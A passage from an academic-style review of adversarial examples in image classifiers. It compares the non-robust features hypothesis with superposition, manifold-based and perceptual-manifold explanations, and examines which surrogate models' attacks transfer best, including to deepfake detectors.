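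Representing those faint changes does little to help an encoder trained without labels do its training task. A masked-image model can fill in a missing patch of a truck almost perfectly without them, and the noise used in diffusion training can obscure them. Li and colleagues then trained the linear layer on the same images, labelled "dog". If the encoder had discarded the perturbation, the linear layer would have nothing to predict that label from and would score low, even if the encoder represented trucks and dogs very well.

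The low scores therefore don't show that these encoders learned poor representations. Li and colleagues could check this by training the linear layer on natural photographs, as their formal definition of usefulness appears to require. A sharp rise in the scores would mean that the encoders had learned the visible content and ignored the perturbations.

Some of their other results point the same way. They also built non-robust sets from the three kinds of model that use no labels, starting once from noise and once from photographs. These are the accuracies of new supervised and contrastive classifiers on CIFAR-10:

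| Model used to build the set | Supervised, from noise | Supervised, from photographs | Contrastive, from noise | Contrastive, from photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 22.2% | 60.0% | 41.8% |
| Masked-image | 12.0% | 14.1% | 21.7% | 9.3% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 9.9% |

In all three cases, contrastive learning did better with images that started from noise than with images that started from photographs, the opposite of what Ilyas and colleagues had found for supervised learning. This would be expected if an encoder trained without labels learns the visible content of a photograph instead of the non-robust features, since images that start from noise have no such content.

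Li and colleagues emphasise that features usually work best under the objective they came from. The contrastive and diffusion sets fit this pattern, with the diffusion set giving a new diffusion model 31.1%. The masked-image set barely fits it, giving a new masked-image model 22.2% and a contrastive one 21.7%.

The 60.0% result suggests that non-robust features can arise without supervised classification, which counts against the view that they are shortcuts created by it. Neither the source encoder nor the new one used labels, and the images looked like noise, yet a linear layer could classify ordinary photographs using the new encoder's features.

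### Do attacks transfer between training objectives?

Li and colleagues made two comparisons, both with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The first varied the attacker's loss. Raising the contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%, while attacking the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. Much of this difference comes from details of the contrastive loss. When the attack used the simpler goal of pushing the encoder's output for the altered image away from its output for the original, accuracy fell to 33.2%.

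The second comparison is more relevant to transfer between models. Li and colleagues put a linear layer on each encoder, attacked each classifier through its classification loss, and tested the adversarial examples on all the others. The classifiers included supervised versions of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3. Examples transferred well among these three but poorly between models trained with different objectives, even when the supervised and contrastive models were both ResNets. Li and colleagues conclude that the training objective affects transfer much more than the architecture does.

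The comparison between the two ResNets is the best evidence for this. The masked-image model was a transformer and the diffusion model a U-Net, another type of network, so their low transfer rates reflect a change of architecture as well as of objective. The three supervised models were all convolutional. Architecture can matter a great deal too, since a ResNet-50's examples seldom fooled the vision transformer in Wang and colleagues' tests.

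The hypothesis predicts that adversarial examples will transfer poorly between models that use different features, and Li and colleagues used this reasoning to predict poor transfer from the low usefulness scores. Their result would have counted against the hypothesis if the models had shared non-robust features and adversarial examples had still failed to transfer, or if examples had transferred easily between models with few features in common.

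The results challenge the idea that any models trained on the same data will learn similar non-robust features. The claim has to specify the training objective as well as the data.

Whether this makes them "not real features" depends on the definition of "real", and the backdoor analogy is a poor reason for adopting this definition. A backdoor works only on images where the attacker has added the pattern, whereas the patterns in the relabelled and feature-matched sets also help with unaltered photographs. A pattern can be a genuine regularity of the data even if it is of little use for filling in missing patches.

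### Is the robust set really robust?

Li and colleagues also challenged the finding that standard training on D_R, the robust feature-matched set, produces a partly robust network. They tested with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks that is less likely than PGD alone to overstate robustness. In the conference version, a network trained on such a set kept 15.71% accuracy under PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5, but only 3.65% under AutoAttack. They suggested that the original network might have seemed robust only because the attack was weak.

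Their revised version reports 18.93% under AutoAttack for the same kind of set and budget. This is close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported with PGD, so a weak attack no longer looks like the explanation. Ordinary data augmentation with random flips, crops and colour changes raised accuracy under the L2 attack from 8.24% to 20.76%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose only from 77.82% to 82.51%.

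The robustness does not carry over to the other objectives. With an L-infinity budget of 4/255, encoders trained without labels on a robust set scored between 0.23% and 2.73%, about the same as encoders trained on natural images. Li and colleagues infer that robust features alone are not enough to make a model robust and that some of the vulnerability comes from the model.

Crawford and colleagues dispute that reading because their score had suggested that networks learn non-robust features again from D_R. To check, they built a second-generation set by matching the activations of a network trained on D_R. If that network had relied on robust features, the new images should have looked like their labelled classes, but they looked mostly like their starting photographs, as D_NR images do. If Crawford and colleagues are right, the network's fragility is weak evidence of how far robust features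 alone could protect a model.

### Non-robust features in unaltered photographs

Relabelled sets contain features that an attacker has strengthened. *Natural Jammers* instead looks for the effects of non-robust features in ImageNet's 50,000 ordinary validation images. Zhang and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 1. Both models were right on 33,071 images and both were wrong on 9,787. Only the standard model was right on 5,002, and only the robust model was right on the remaining 2,140. Zhang and colleagues call these 2,140 images "jammed" because they believe that non-robust features caused the standard model's errors.

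If non-robust features caused all the disagreements, they would have helped on more than twice as many images as they harmed, which fits the definition of a useful feature.

To test the explanation, Zhang and colleagues removed fine detail from the images with a filter. The standard model's accuracy on the jammed images rose from 0% to 31.8%. With somewhat stronger filtering, its accuracy on the 5,002 images that only it had classified correctly fell from 100% to 23.7%. Both changes are in the expected direction, but the standard model's answers defined the groups, so its accuracy could only rise from 0% and fall from 100%. Any two imperfect models will disagree on some images, and many of those will be borderline cases where a small alteration can change a model's answer. Running the same test on two standard models with different random starts would show how much of the effect is due to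 robustness.

The group's membership is unstable: cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 of the 2,140 images out of the jammed group and 873 others in. Simple arithmetic may explain much of why the group's size stays nearly constant, which Zhang and colleagues see as a paradox. The number of images that only the standard model gets right, minus the number that only the robust model gets right, always equals the difference in the models' accuracies multiplied by 50,000. A small crop that barely affects either accuracy will therefore barely change the difference between the two counts, even if many images change places.

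A third test put the fine detail of a jammed image onto another photograph that both models had classified correctly. The standard model gave the jammed image's wrong label to only 0.17% of these hybrids. The detail's misleading effect seems to depend on the picture around it, though the second photograph's coarse content also gave the model good evidence for the right answer. Such dependence is consistent with Park and colleagues' finding that networks learn less from perturbations that work on many images.

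The jammed images also differ between architectures. Zhang and colleagues measured overlap as the number of images in both groups divided by the number in either. It was typically below 0.15 between architectures, compared with 0.40 to 0.47 when only the robust model's training budget changed. Two random groups of this size would overlap by about 0.02, so there may be some agreement between architectures, but hard images would produce some anyway.

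This is a reason to doubt that different architectures use non-robust features in the same way, but it doesn't rule out shared features as a cause of transfer. On an ordinary photograph, a model may score the top classes almost equally, so small differences in how two models weight the same features can determine which one makes a mistake. An attacker pushes many features towards one class at once, which can fool both models despite those differences.

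## Could shared internal geometry explain transfer better than shared input features?

Shared internal geometry has so far explained transfer better only in small artificial networks. Researchers raised the transfer rate between such networks from 5% to 98% by leading them to arrange the same features in the same way. Shared input features are therefore not always enough for transfer. Several recent accounts start from this kind of geometry rather than patterns in the data, but they explain models' vulnerability better than transfer, and none of the papers proposing them measured transfer between image classifiers.

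### How overlapping features interfere

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer with d units can give each feature a direction in d-dimensional space, but at most d directions can be perpendicular to one another. If the layer stores more than d features, some of their directions must overlap.

Suppose feature i has the direction vᵢ, of length 1, and is active with strength aᵢ. The layer's state h is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ, and later layers can read feature j by taking a dot product:

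vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is the interference from other features, with each activation weighted by that feature's overlap with feature j. Most features are inactive on ordinary inputs, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural inputs never contain.

A network might represent three features in two dimensions, with v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.71, 0.71). If features 1 and 2 are fully active and feature 3 is absent, the readout for feature 3 is 0 + 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.42. That is higher than the readout of about 1 that the network would give if only feature 3 were fully active.

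### A task with a known best attack

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task for which they could calculate the best attack. Each input lists amounts of evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into fewer hidden units than there are classes, so it must store the classes in superposition. It then computes a score for each class, and still gets more than 95% of the answers right. Because the rule is exact, they could check whether an altered input still belonged to its original class, and they counted an attack as successful only if it did.

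The perturbation that raises the score of class t over that of class s fastest, for a given L2 length, is

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ (w_t − w_s)

where Wₑ is the matrix that maps inputs to hidden units and w_t is the direction the network uses to read class t. In the trained networks, each class's reading direction nearly matched the direction in which its evidence entered. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for class i in proportion to vᵢ · (v_t − v_s), even if class i has nothing to do with s or t.

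In the three-feature example, an attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the inputs in the proportions (−1, 1, 0). If a second network uses v₃ = (0.71, −0.71) and is otherwise the same, its best attack is (−1, 1, −1.41), which changes the evidence for class 3 most. An attack computed on the first network is 71% as effective on the second as the second's own best attack. The direct change to classes 1 and 2 carries over because any accurate network would respond to it. With more classes in the same space, changes to unrelated classes make up more of the perturbation, and less of it carries over.

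The perturbations PGD found were close to the predicted ones. Their cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two hidden units, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten units and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 units, compared with 0 for random directions. This is a weak test because in a linear network the formula is exactly the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and PGD follows gradients.

The experiments that varied the amount of superposition are more informative. When the network had as many hidden units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With two hidden units, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. A network with five hidden units and 20 classes scored higher, at 33.5%, so having more classes doesn't explain the drop.

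### Making the geometry converge

Rotating all of a network's feature directions together doesn't change the overlaps between them or the best attack. Two networks should therefore share adversarial examples if their patterns of overlap match, even if their weights look unrelated.

Stevinson and colleagues controlled how closely the networks' internal arrangements agreed by changing which inputs tended to be active together in the training data. A network makes fewer errors if classes that often appear together interfere little with each other. When the inputs were independent, almost any arrangement worked. When they linked classes in pairs, the members of each pair became perpendicular, but the rest of the arrangement could still vary. When each class tended to appear with its neighbours in a cycle, the networks all learned nearly the same arrangement.

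| Inputs in the training data | Similarity of overlaps (six classes, two hidden units) | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Linked in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Linked in a cycle | 0.92 | 98% |

Similarity here is the correlation between two networks' overlaps, averaged over 45 pairs of networks with different random starts.

In all three conditions, an accurate network had to use the same evidence from the same inputs. With independent inputs, the networks used this evidence but shared almost no adversarial examples. Waseda and colleagues made a related point with a hand-chosen perturbation, but here the standard attack failed to transfer. The features hypothesis must therefore keep the condition that models use their shared features in similar ways.

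The three conditions also used different data, so something besides the geometry may have changed, such as the typical distance from an input to the decision boundary. A cleaner test would compare pairs of networks within one condition to see whether pairs with more similar overlaps share more adversarial examples.

### The test on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on ordinary image datasets, with a narrow layer of m units just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation changed each class's score and compared this with the overlaps w_c · (w_t − w_s) in the final layer. They left out the source and target classes, since those would match automatically. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for an L-infinity budget of 2/255.

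| Units in the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of attack with overlaps | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

As predicted, the correlation with the overlaps rose as the layer got narrower. ResNet-50s showed the same trend while staying above 94% accurate. Strong weight decay had the same effect without a narrow layer, by reducing the effective dimension of the activations.

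Part of the correlation comes from how the network calculates its scores. Each score is a dot product of w_c with the narrow layer's activations, so an attack that moves those activations by Δh changes the score of class c by w_c · Δh. The correlation then mainly measures whether Δh points roughly along w_t − w_s, the most efficient direction for the attacker. It doesn't explain how tiny changes to pixels move the activations so far.

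The last column is a bigger problem for the idea that overlap in this layer causes the vulnerability. Average overlap fell by four-fifths between the narrowest and widest layers, but accuracy under attack hardly changed. Stevinson and colleagues use the same figures to argue that low capacity does not cause the vulnerability. The figures also suggest these networks have some other weakness, perhaps interference in earlier layers, that is enough on its own to make them vulnerable.

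This is compatible with Stevinson and colleagues' claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. They found that vision transformers with different random starts develop similar overlaps, with a correlation of 0.99 for two units and 0.80 for ten. But they report no transfer rates between image classifiers, so their evidence that similar overlaps lead to shared adversarial examples comes from the artificial task.

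### Is this a rival to shared features?

Stevinson and colleagues mostly describe the same sharing as the features hypothesis, but at another level. They distinguish their view by saying that one feature can be robust or fragile depending on how a network encodes it. But Ilyas and colleagues define a feature broadly, as any function of the input, and a readout with its interference is such a function. Two networks with different overlaps compute different functions, so in that sense they don't share the feature. Both accounts also trace the similarity between models to the data.

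The shared-geometry and shared-features explanations differ on whether what the models share has to be predictive. Interference could make two networks respond alike to a combination of inputs that has no relation to the class in new data. Adversarial examples built from that combination would transfer widely but be useless as training data, which the features hypothesis could not easily explain.

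To test this on the artificial task, an experimenter could attack a network trained on the cyclic data while changing only the evidence for classes other than s and t. If interference explains transfer, these perturbations should still fool other networks with the same geometry. The experimenter would then relabel the altered inputs with randomly chosen target classes and train a new network on them. Under the features hypothesis, perturbations that transfer should also help the new network classify ordinary inputs. The attack must leave the evidence for s and t unchanged because it could otherwise add genuine evidence for the target class, which a new network could learn from under either account.

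A second test, on photographs, would measure how well adversarial examples transfer between vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. When Stevinson and colleagues fine-tuned such a model, it reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the arrangement of classes in its narrow layer varied randomly between runs. They suggest that networks trained only on CIFAR-10 develop similar overlaps because the same pairs of classes are hard for them to distinguish. Adversarial examples should transfer poorly between the fine-tuned networks if these overlaps govern transfer, but well if shared input patterns do, because all the networks inherited the same features from ImageNet.

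### Is superposition the main cause of vulnerability?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, take seriously the stronger possibility that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and are trained to reconstruct the input. Small overlaps between features can add up in such a network. If every pair of features overlaps by 0.2 or −0.2, which is about the smallest typical overlap that 100 directions in 20 dimensions allow, two fully active features can shift the readout of a third by at most 0.4. But an attacker who changes the other 99 inputs by 0.05 each, each in the direction that raises the readout, shifts it by 99 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1, which is as much as fully activating the feature. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account uses the same arithmetic, with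 weights instead of overlaps.

Gorton and Lewis manipulated superposition by changing how many features were present in a typical input. Sparser inputs let a network store more features, and networks that stored more were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. They also tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training reduced superposition. In the networks they compared directly, the average overlap between features was about twice as large without adversarial training as with it.

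Gorton and Lewis could not set the amount of superposition in a ResNet-18, so they compared ImageNet networks that had been through different amounts of adversarial training. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare them, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. It rebuilt the robust networks' activations more accurately with the same number of active features, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. They say they have no other explanation, but activations that vary mainly along a few directions would also be easier to rebuild, however much the features overlap.

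They also counted active features in the last stage of the ResNet-18. Clean images activated 126 on average, PGD examples 351, and examples from a one-step attack 128. The increase under PGD is what they expected if attacks work by interference. But the one-step attack barely changed the count, so the increase may occur only with strong attacks, not with adversarial examples in general.

Gorton and Lewis list transfer among the phenomena that superposition should explain, but they ran no transfer experiment and did not repeat the relabelling experiment. They explain the relabelling experiment's result by saying that perturbations encode "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", so training on them helps with clean images.

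Superposition alone does not support that reading. Suppose the source network's direction for "frog" overlaps with its directions for wheels and sand. An attack that aims for "frog" would then add faint traces of wheels and sand, and a new network trained on the attacked images, relabelled "frog", would learn to associate those traces with frogs. This would not help it recognise real frogs unless the added patterns were related to frogs in the data, as Ilyas and colleagues proposed. So on relabelled data, the superposition account relies on the non-robust features hypothesis more than it competes with it.

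The two explanations predict different effects from adding dimensions. If superposition is the primary cause, a network with enough dimensions to store the same features separately should become much more robust, even with the same training data. The features hypothesis predicts that it would stay vulnerable as long as the data contained useful but fragile patterns. In Stevinson and colleagues' table, accuracy under attack stays nearly constant as width increases, which favours the features hypothesis, though they widened only one layer.

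### Joining the two vocabularies

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which reduces superposition because the network has fewer features to store. The experiments use the same toy network, with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Elimadi multiplied 30 of the input features by 6 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels tested. A network with standard training kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels.

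The match is perfect, but the construction makes a match easy to get. At the highest sparsity, an active weak feature has a value of about 0.19 and the attack budget is roughly 0.9, so the attacker can erase or imitate such a feature several times over. The network also reconstructs its input instead of predicting a label, so "useful" means something different than in the original definition, as Elimadi acknowledges.

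The experiment shows that the two vocabularies can describe one process, but it doesn't test transfer or relabelled data. It also leaves open why the weak features are fragile, which may be because they are small or because they overlap with other features. Repeating the training with 100 hidden units, enough to give every feature its own dimension, would help distinguish these explanations. If adversarial training still removed the 70 weak features, overlap could not be the reason for their removal.

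### A boundary that clings to the images

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, look at the decision boundary instead of the hidden layers. Like Tanay and Griffin, they picture natural images as lying on a thin sheet in the space of all possible images. They argue that the boundary moves close to this sheet early in training and then stays there. Later training only adds shallow dimples to the boundary, so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. An adversarial perturbation moves an image a short way off the sheet and across the boundary. The perturbation looks like noise because it is nearly perpendicular to every direction in which natural images vary.

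This picture offers a simple explanation of the shifted-target experiment. Height here means distance from the sheet. Suppose the first network classifies anything above its boundary as a cat, and the boundary runs at height −ε under the cats and +ε over the other animals. The attacker raises a bird to +2ε to turn it into a "cat", and lowers a cat to −2ε to turn it into a "deer". A second network trained on these images must have a boundary below the raised birds, at about +ε, and above the lowered cats, at about −ε. This nearly matches the first network's boundary, so the second network also classifies an ordinary cat, at height 0, as a cat.

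The explanation assumes that the second network separates the images by height, although it could separate the new labels just as well by the images' visible content. It also doesn't easily explain why a new network learned almost nothing from Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which crossed the source network's boundary and carried the target labels. A thin sheet in 3,072-dimensional space has thousands of perpendicular directions, so the second network can recover a useful boundary only if "up" is a direction that other networks would also use.

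Shamir and colleagues name transfer as their main open problem, and they hope that the common shape of the sheet will help explain it. But the same gap appears here, because the shape determines only which directions leave the sheet, not which of them a network will treat as "cat". Predictive patterns too faint for people to notice could determine which. Shamir and colleagues themselves associate the directions off the sheet with non-robust features, and they call the two accounts complementary.

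### Objections to the dimpled picture

Yannic Kilcher disagreed with the dimpled manifold model in a video, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Research Paper Explained), and proposed a "stretchy feature model" instead. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) object to all explanations based on leaving the data manifold, because Stutz and colleagues (2019) had found adversarial examples on it. Shamir and colleagues also made adversarial examples on the manifold, but these needed much larger perturbations.

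Shamir and colleagues' main evidence is that perturbations are nearly perpendicular to an approximation of the sheet, which they built with a network that compresses and restores images. This is weak evidence by itself because, as they acknowledge, random noise is also mostly perpendicular to the sheet. If the sheet has a hundredth as many dimensions as the whole space, the part of the noise that lies along the sheet is only about a tenth as long as the noise itself. The perturbations would have to be clearly more perpendicular than noise for this to be strong evidence.

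Later theory supports part of this explanation. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed et al., 2023) proved that standard training leaves two-layer networks with large gradients perpendicular to the data when the data lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) lists further theoretical work that connects vulnerability to the gap between the dimension of the data and that of the input space.

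But this theory makes transfer harder to explain. If the data lie exactly on a flat sheet, training leaves the first layer's weights at their random starting values in the directions perpendicular to the sheet, as it does for the always-zero coordinates in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*. Adversarial examples would then mostly fail to transfer. Real networks do share adversarial examples, which suggests that natural images vary slightly off any such sheet in ways that help predict the label. Training a classifier only on what the compression network fails to restore would test this.

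The dimpled model and the features hypothesis conflict more directly over robust models. Shamir and colleagues argue that adversarial training produces a similar boundary with deeper dimples, while Ilyas and colleagues argue that it makes the model rely on different features. To test this, an experimenter could gradually enlarge the perturbations in adversarial examples made on a standard model. If the boundaries differ only in depth, the enlarged perturbations should move the images across the robust model's boundary into the same wrong class. If the robust model does not rely on the features in the perturbations, they should have little more effect than random noise of the same size.

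### Classes that fill the space of images

Salvatore and colleagues study all the images that a network assigns to one class with at least 90% confidence, which they call its perceptual manifold for that class. To sample this set, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network is confident enough. They then estimate the set's effective dimension from the variances λᵢ of the samples along independent directions:

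dimension = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that each class fills so much of the space that every image lies close to every class, which makes adversarial examples unavoidable. Among the 18 networks they compared, the more robust ones had lower dimensions, down to about 250.

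The dimension may be more a measure of the network's vulnerability than an explanation of it. The samples start as noise, and a fragile network becomes confident after only a tiny change, so the samples remain almost pure noise. The formula gives an estimated dimension of about 3,063 for a million images of pure noise. A robust network requires larger and more structured changes, which would lower the estimate. The dimension and the network's robustness may therefore both reflect how much an image has to change before the network changes its answer.

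Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features can't be the only cause of vulnerability, because robust networks compress the whole set of images they classify confidently instead of just ignoring certain features. This objection is not strong, because ignoring features can itself compress that set. A network that ignores faint patterns becomes confident only when an image contains visible ones, and far fewer images do. Engstrom and colleagues had also already accepted that high dimensionality can make models vulnerable, and they classed the resulting adversarial examples as bugs.

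Salvatore and colleagues did not test transfer or relabelled data, and their account gives little reason to expect either effect. Even if a photograph of a dog is close to the "cat" region in two networks, the shortest path to that region may differ between them. The DVERGE ensembles show that this can happen, since they stayed vulnerable to direct attack although few adversarial examples transferred between their members. The account is therefore an alternative to the non-robust features hypothesis for explaining why networks are vulnerable, but it explains little about why adversarial examples transfer.

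A good test would be to collect the noise-like samples that a standard network confidently assigns to each class, and train a new network on them with those classes as labels. The new network should recognise real images better than chance if the samples contain non-robust features, but not if they only reflect how much space each class fills. Earlier results on CIFAR-10 are mixed. New networks learned a good deal from the noise-started D_NR images, but almost nothing from the perturbed noise that Kumano and colleagues used.

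## Which surrogates should transfer best if the hypothesis is right, and do they?

If the hypothesis is right, adversarial examples should transfer best from surrogates that have learned the same brittle features as the target, and poorly from surrogates trained to ignore such features. The evidence on shared training data fits this well. The evidence on robust surrogates fits less well, because a little adversarial training makes a surrogate's examples transfer better, and even strongly robust surrogates do well when the perturbation budget is large. The hypothesis can explain both results if it is amended to say which brittle features different models share.

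### Deriving the predictions

A model's features depend on its training data and objective, so a surrogate trained on the same data and task as the target should, other things being equal, transfer better than one trained on different data. The poor transfer between training objectives already suggested this. The surrogate's accuracy should matter much less, because a model can be accurate while relying on features that the target doesn't use.

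Adversarial training penalizes a model for using any feature that an attacker can reverse within the training budget. In the worked example with 100 weak coordinates, an attacker whose surrogate ignored those coordinates would have no reason to change them, so a target that averaged them would be unaffected. Examples made on a strongly robust surrogate should therefore transfer poorly to standard models. Examples made on a standard surrogate should also fail on a robust target. Two robust models might still share adversarial examples if adversarial training leaves them with the same features, though an attacker would need a larger budget to reverse those features.

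All of this depends on how the budget used to train the surrogate compares with the budget used to attack it. A feature that withstands an L2 change of 0.1 may be easy to reverse with a change of 20. Transfer to standard models does not fall steadily as the surrogate's training budget rises from zero, although the simplest reading of the hypothesis predicts that it should, because every increase removes something the targets use.

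### Shared data, shared pretraining, shared architecture

The cleanest test of the prediction about data comes from detectors of deepfakes, which are face images manipulated or generated with AI. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six network architectures (backbones), two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five training sets. Four of the training sets each contained one family of manipulation, such as face swapping or face editing, and the fifth contained all four.

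They perturbed 2,000 fake images against each detector, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, so that it would classify them as authentic. They then tested the perturbed images on the other 59 detectors, counting only images that the target detector had classified correctly before the perturbation. One of the two attacks they used was a version of AutoAttack, the standard combination of attacks. The other, CW-EOT, averages its loss over small random rotations, shifts, rescalings and noise, so the perturbation has to keep working when the image changes a little.

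For each factor, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that did not, holding the other factors fixed. The table gives the increase in transfer rate, in percentage points.

| What the two detectors share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Architecture family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

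All eight increases are statistically significant, and they are large compared with the average transfer rates of 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW-EOT. Identical starting weights are not the main reason for the effect of pretraining, since 750 of the 870 matched comparisons behind that row involve two different backbones, which cannot share weights. But the two kinds of pretraining differ in both images and objective, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the images from that of the objective.

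The difference between the attacks also fits the hypothesis. Crawford and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial examples usually survive small alterations to the image, while examples built from one network's quirks usually don't. An attack that has to survive such alterations should therefore rely more on patterns learned from data, and its success should depend more on shared data than on a shared backbone, as it did here. Mamede and colleagues similarly suggest that a shared backbone produces similar local geometry and shared data produces overlapping cues, but they did not measure gradients or internal representations. CW-EOT also pushes the image some way past the detector's threshold, which could help it transfer for reasons unrelated to shared features.

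The face-editing results fit the hypothesis less well. Although the combined training set contains the face-editing images, only 13% to 14% of CW-EOT examples transferred between detectors trained on everything and detectors trained on face editing alone, compared with 24% to 34% for the other three families. A detector trained on the mixture may not use the cues that a detector trained only on face editing relies on. Each of the 60 detectors was trained only once, so it is unclear how much these figures would vary with the random initialization.

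### Accurate surrogates that transfer badly

Results in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* support the prediction about accuracy. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 in different ways and tested the surrogates' PGD examples on four standard networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121). The table averages the results over the four targets, for an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Mixup blends images and labels, as described earlier, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and label smoothing replaces the certain label "dog" with something like "90% dog".

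| Surrogate's training | Untargeted transfer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.1% | 46.1% |
| Mixup, strong | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| CutMix, strong | 19.1% | 3.0% |
| Label smoothing, strong | 52.9% | 15.1% |
| Adversarial training, small budget | 86.9% | 60.3% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | 97.1% | 77.7% |

Zhang and colleagues report that the augmentations that gave the best accuracy on new images also gave the worst transfer. They attribute this to a shift in the training data. A surrogate trained on blended or patched images learns from a different distribution than its targets did, and its loss gradients align less with theirs.

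Relabelling experiments by Yang, Khanna and colleagues had already suggested that new networks learn less from a mixup model's perturbations. Mixup therefore seems to reduce both how well perturbations transfer and how much new networks learn from them, as we would expect if both depend on the same patterns.

Label smoothing is harder to explain with the hypothesis. It cut targeted transfer by two-thirds, even though it leaves the images unchanged and only trains the network to be less confident. It isn't obvious why softer labels would lead a network to learn different features. Perhaps they mostly change the gradients that the attack follows.

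### Slightly robust surrogates

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon adversarially trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of small L2 budgets. They then used each network to make adversarial examples with an L2 budget of 2, and tested these on standard models with other architectures. Untargeted transfer improved slightly for training budgets up to 1/8, peaking near 1/16, and declined at larger budgets. Targeted transfer barely worked from a standard surrogate but worked much better from one trained with a budget of about 1/16.

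Their follow-up, *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, moved the experiment to ImageNet. The surrogates were ResNet-50s that differed in their L2 training budget. Each of the 1,000 test images came from a different class and was randomly assigned a target class. The attack took 300 steps with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. The table shows how often some of the target models predicted the assigned class.

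| Target model | Standard surrogate | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 (second version) | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

These effects are large, because a model that chose its wrong answers at random from 1,000 classes would almost never pick the intended one. CLIP had learned to match pictures with captions, not to classify them. The decline continues beyond a training budget of 1, but at 1 the surrogate still beat the standard one on eight of the ten targets that Springer and colleagues compared directly.

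They propose two reasons. The first is that non-robust features are often entangled with robust ones, meaning that a fragile detail is part of a larger pattern that people recognise. For example, the texture of a dog's nose and the shape of the whole animal both predict "dog". The second is that robust features are more universal. Many details of a dog are about equally predictive, so two standard networks may learn different ones, whereas a robust network has to use something that other networks use too. On this view, transfer eventually declines as robustness increases because a very robust network does not use much of what standard networks rely on.

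A small calculation shows how mild adversarial training could make a surrogate's attacks transfer better. Suppose ten fragile details each indicate "dog" equally well, and each standard model averages two of them, chosen at random. If the surrogate is a standard model, an attack with an L2 budget of ε shifts its two details by 0.71ε each. Another standard model uses neither detail in 62% of cases, and on average its score moves by only 0.14ε. Now suppose the surrogate averages all ten details. The same budget moves its score by 0.32ε instead of 0.71ε, and adversarial training favors this lower sensitivity. But the attack now shifts all ten details by 0.32ε each, so every standard model's score also moves by 0.32ε, more than twice the earlier average. If further adversarial training makes the surrogate stop using the details, transfer falls again.

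A standard ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 pixel values, so a perturbation that changes each by 16/255 has an L2 length of about 24. That is about 240 times the training budget of the surrogate that did best on most targets. The features of a "slightly robust" network are therefore still non-robust at the budget the attacker used. The table therefore gives no evidence that examples transfer by exploiting features that an attacker cannot reverse.

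### Are the features really entangled?

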